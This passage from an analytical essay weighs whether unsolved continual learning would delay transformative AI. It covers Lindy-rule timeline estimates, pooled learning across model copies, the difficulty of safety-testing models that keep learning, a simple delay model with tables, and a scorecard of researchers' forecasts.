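The best reason to doubt that automated research would solve continual learning is that the solution may need open-ended science, in which somebody has to choose the target. O'Neill distinguishes this from research with a clear, measurable target. For example, when DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token of a large body of text instead. O'Neill doesn't know whether AI can make that kind of choice. If it can't, automated researchers might perfect existing methods and then get stuck.

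Experiments on learning over months are also slow. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a new method helps a model master a video game, but testing whether it helps a model develop an editor's judgement over six months could take six months. Adding researchers wouldn't shorten the wait, because an audience wouldn't react any faster. Simulated workplaces would shorten the experiment, but only if success in them carries over to real ones.

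These objections are weaker if the learner is the whole company, because its staff, its records and each new generation of models carry lessons forward even if no single model does. The agents that Qin and colleagues tested started faster with experience but didn't become better researchers, yet research at Anthropic has apparently sped up a great deal. So it seems likely that AI can greatly accelerate AI research without learning on the job, but less certain that it can take over the whole process.

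### How soon a missing method might arrive

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that even the need for an entirely new method would buy little time. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which he wrote in May 2026, applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted n years will probably last about n more. One version of the rule is

P(no successor within s years) = n / (n + s).

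Alexander doesn't state this formula, but it reproduces his numbers. The transformer is nine years old, so an equally important successor has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. He dates modern deep learning to 16 years ago, so a comparable advance has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

He thinks the actual wait would be shorter, because the field now has far more researchers and will soon have help from AI itself. Companies could also adopt a new method quickly. Most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into building bigger models, and companies now have the computers to do that. He expects them to ignore alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had.

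Alexander observes that three to five years is about how long people who expect language models to be enough think transformative AI will take. But this compares his early scenario, which has a 25% chance, with their typical one. The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 27 years.

The result also depends on which starting date we use. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting 37 years ago, so the rule gives only a 25% chance of a solution within 12 years. Reasoning models are two years old, so an advance of that size has an even chance of arriving within two years. The estimate based on forgetting is surely too pessimistic, since early researchers had tiny networks, but the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two dates. Alexander is still right that someone who is certain we need a new method can't rule out finding it in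 the next few years.

Some people claim that the necessary techniques already exist but nobody has scaled them up. They usually cite two Google designs, Hope and the earlier Titans. In Titans, a small memory module changes its weights when it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays fixed. According to the publication Transformer, Google tested versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion weights. Transformer also quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton as saying that it still seemed far from useful beyond toy tasks. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, who led the work, how far it had come towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it.

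This claim is hard to refute because researchers built the transformer for translation and only later discovered how much it could do at scale. But a larger model would also need suitable training data, and books and web pages contain few complete records of someone failing at a job, getting feedback and improving over several months.

### A sudden jump or a gradual arrival

Solving continual learning could have a sudden effect because copies of a model can pool what they learn. If 10,000 copies worked in different jobs for a month and combined their lessons, the resulting model would have more than 800 years of working experience, and every copy could start the next month with all of it. In his 2025 essay, Patel suggested that such a system might in practice become superintelligent quite rapidly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

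In his reply, Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and that AI companies would soon carry out training runs of 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a system could learn as efficiently as the best people with as little computation as a brain uses, today's computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. But efficient learning may require much more computation per experience, which would make the jump smaller. Pooling could also fail because clients want opposite things and keep much of their material private, both of which limit shared retraining.

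Patel nevertheless expects companies to release a broken version of continual learning before a full solution, because they gain from releasing innovations early. He therefore expects plenty of warning before a system learns as well as a person. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which developers fine-tune a model on its experience at work every week and eventually every day. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect the time between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider the problem solved. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests this path is realistic, at least for shared models in fields with good automatic tests.

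Even if continual learning improves gradually, its effect on jobs could be abrupt. An employer still needs a video editor if someone has to step in to help the model several times a week, but may not if that happens only twice a year. A modest improvement in learning could reduce the need for help that much in many similar jobs at once.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers test a model before releasing it, and the results apply to the weights they tested. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if a model keeps learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reports. Nathan Lambert would rather companies didn't offer such models to the public, because the companies could use the rapid personal feedback to serve their own interests.

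A testing requirement would slow a released model's learning but not prevent it. Suppose every new version has to pass two weeks of tests. A developer could still collect experience every day, and could release 26 versions a year if it tested one at a time, but customers would always use a model that was at least two weeks out of date. This delay would matter little for learning new software libraries but a great deal for an assistant that should remember this morning's correction. The harness could keep the correction in a note until a new version had learned it.

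Requiring two weeks of human testing for each customer's personal copy would be much more restrictive. A regulator might instead approve the update procedure and set limits on what it may change. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes this approach. A change to a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification, and so doesn't require a new assessment, if the provider specified the change in the original assessment.

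Rules about released products would probably delay the use of continual learning in medicine or banking more than its use inside AI companies. A company can let a model learn from its own research without selling that model, so rules about the pace of research would be more relevant there. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that is met when progress, plausibly because of AI, is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

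### A small model of the delay

A model with three inputs shows how these disagreements affect the date. Let p be the probability that transformative AI needs continual learning. Let c be the number of years, counted from the end of 2026, by which continual learning has an even chance of being solved, and let a be the same for everything else that transformative AI needs. If the chance of success is constant over time, the probability that transformative AI arrives within t years is

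P(t) = (1 − 2^(−t/a)) × (1 − p × 2^(−t/c)).

The first factor is the probability that everything else is ready. In the second factor, 2^(−t/c) is the probability that continual learning is still unsolved, which matters only if transformative AI needs continual learning.

All the numbers here are illustrative. With a = 4, the median date is the end of 2030 if continual learning isn't an obstacle. Suppose p is 50% and c is 6. By the end of 2032, there is a 65% chance that everything else is ready and a 75% chance that continual learning is either solved or unnecessary. Multiplying these gives 48%, so the median comes slightly later, in March 2033. The possible obstacle has delayed the median by 2.2 years. The table shows the delay for other values, with a still at 4.

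| Even chance of a solution by the end of | Delay if p = 25% | Delay if p = 50% | Delay if p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (c = 1) | 0.1 years | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |
| 2029 (c = 3) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 2032 (c = 6) | 1.0 years | 2.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 2035 (c = 9) | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 7.3 years |

If continual learning is solved as soon as Douglas hoped, whether transformative AI needs it makes little difference to the date. If the solution takes a decade, as Karpathy suggested, the most important input is p, the probability that transformative AI needs it. Changing a, the date by which everything else has an even chance of being ready, has less effect on the delay. With p at 50% and c at 6, the delay is 1.8 years if a is the end of 2028 and 2.3 years if a is the end of 2034.

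We can also replace the constant chance of a solution with Alexander's Lindy rule for the transformer. If transformative AI certainly needs a new method as important as the transformer, the median date moves eight years later, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2038. The probability of transformative AI by the end of 2029 falls from 41% to 10%, which still leaves a real chance of an early date.

The two waits are independent in the model, but whatever speeds up one would probably speed up the other. If they were perfectly linked, so that continual learning always took one and a half times as long as everything else, the 4.8-year delay in the table would fall to 2 years.

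Changes in the speed of research matter even more. Suppose transformative AI certainly needs continual learning, c is 6, and automated researchers speed up all progress fivefold from the end of 2028. The median date for transformative AI is then May 2030 with the obstacle and May 2029 without it, so the delay falls from 4.8 years to about one. This is roughly what Patel now expects. The delay shrinks this much only if AI can automate research before it can learn on the job.

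Progress could also slow down. In 2025 Patel argued that companies could not keep increasing their training computation more than fourfold a year beyond 2030, and that the annual chance of human-level AI would then fall sharply. If all progress ran at half speed from the end of 2030, the median date would still be the end of 2030 without the obstacle, but August 2040 with it. The obstacle can therefore delay transformative AI by one year or nearly ten, depending on whether AI takes over AI research before growth in computation slows.

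Even a deliberately simple forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes*, has eight parameters. Its forecast in February 2026 was that 99% of AI research and development would be automated around 2032.

### How the forecasts have fared

The table lists the main forecasts, most of which nobody can score yet.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
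| *AI 2027* author | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents can do everything a colleague can | About ten years |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved satisfactorily | During 2026 |
| Schulman | September 2026 | AI surpasses top experts in all work on a computer | Three to four years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
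| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |

Forecasts still vary widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. After METR's report, many forecasters, including the *AI 2027* team, moved their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of this change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

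Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that even the people who expected fast progress, himself included, expected too little. Mathematics is the clearest case. Patel recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, two years before one solved a Millennium Prize problem. Douglas's forecast about continual learning, however, seems to have expected too much.

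This progress is strong evidence against the view that models without continual learning would soon stop improving at well-defined tasks. It is weaker evidence against Patel's original argument that models could improve at such tasks and still not replace employees. Revenue gives some evidence on that argument. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), an article by Benjamin Todd, reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Customers were evidently finding much more use for models that didn't learn on the job, although by November Patel was asking Christiano why the growth was slowing.

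The effect on employment has been smaller. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) observes that AI has transformed programming and mathematics far more than law, architecture or sales, and that even the software industry has not seen mass unemployment. He doesn't expect massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028. He attributes this to the gap between simulated training and the real world, which overlaps with a failure to learn on the job but is not the same problem. A model trained in better environments might close that gap without learning anything after release.
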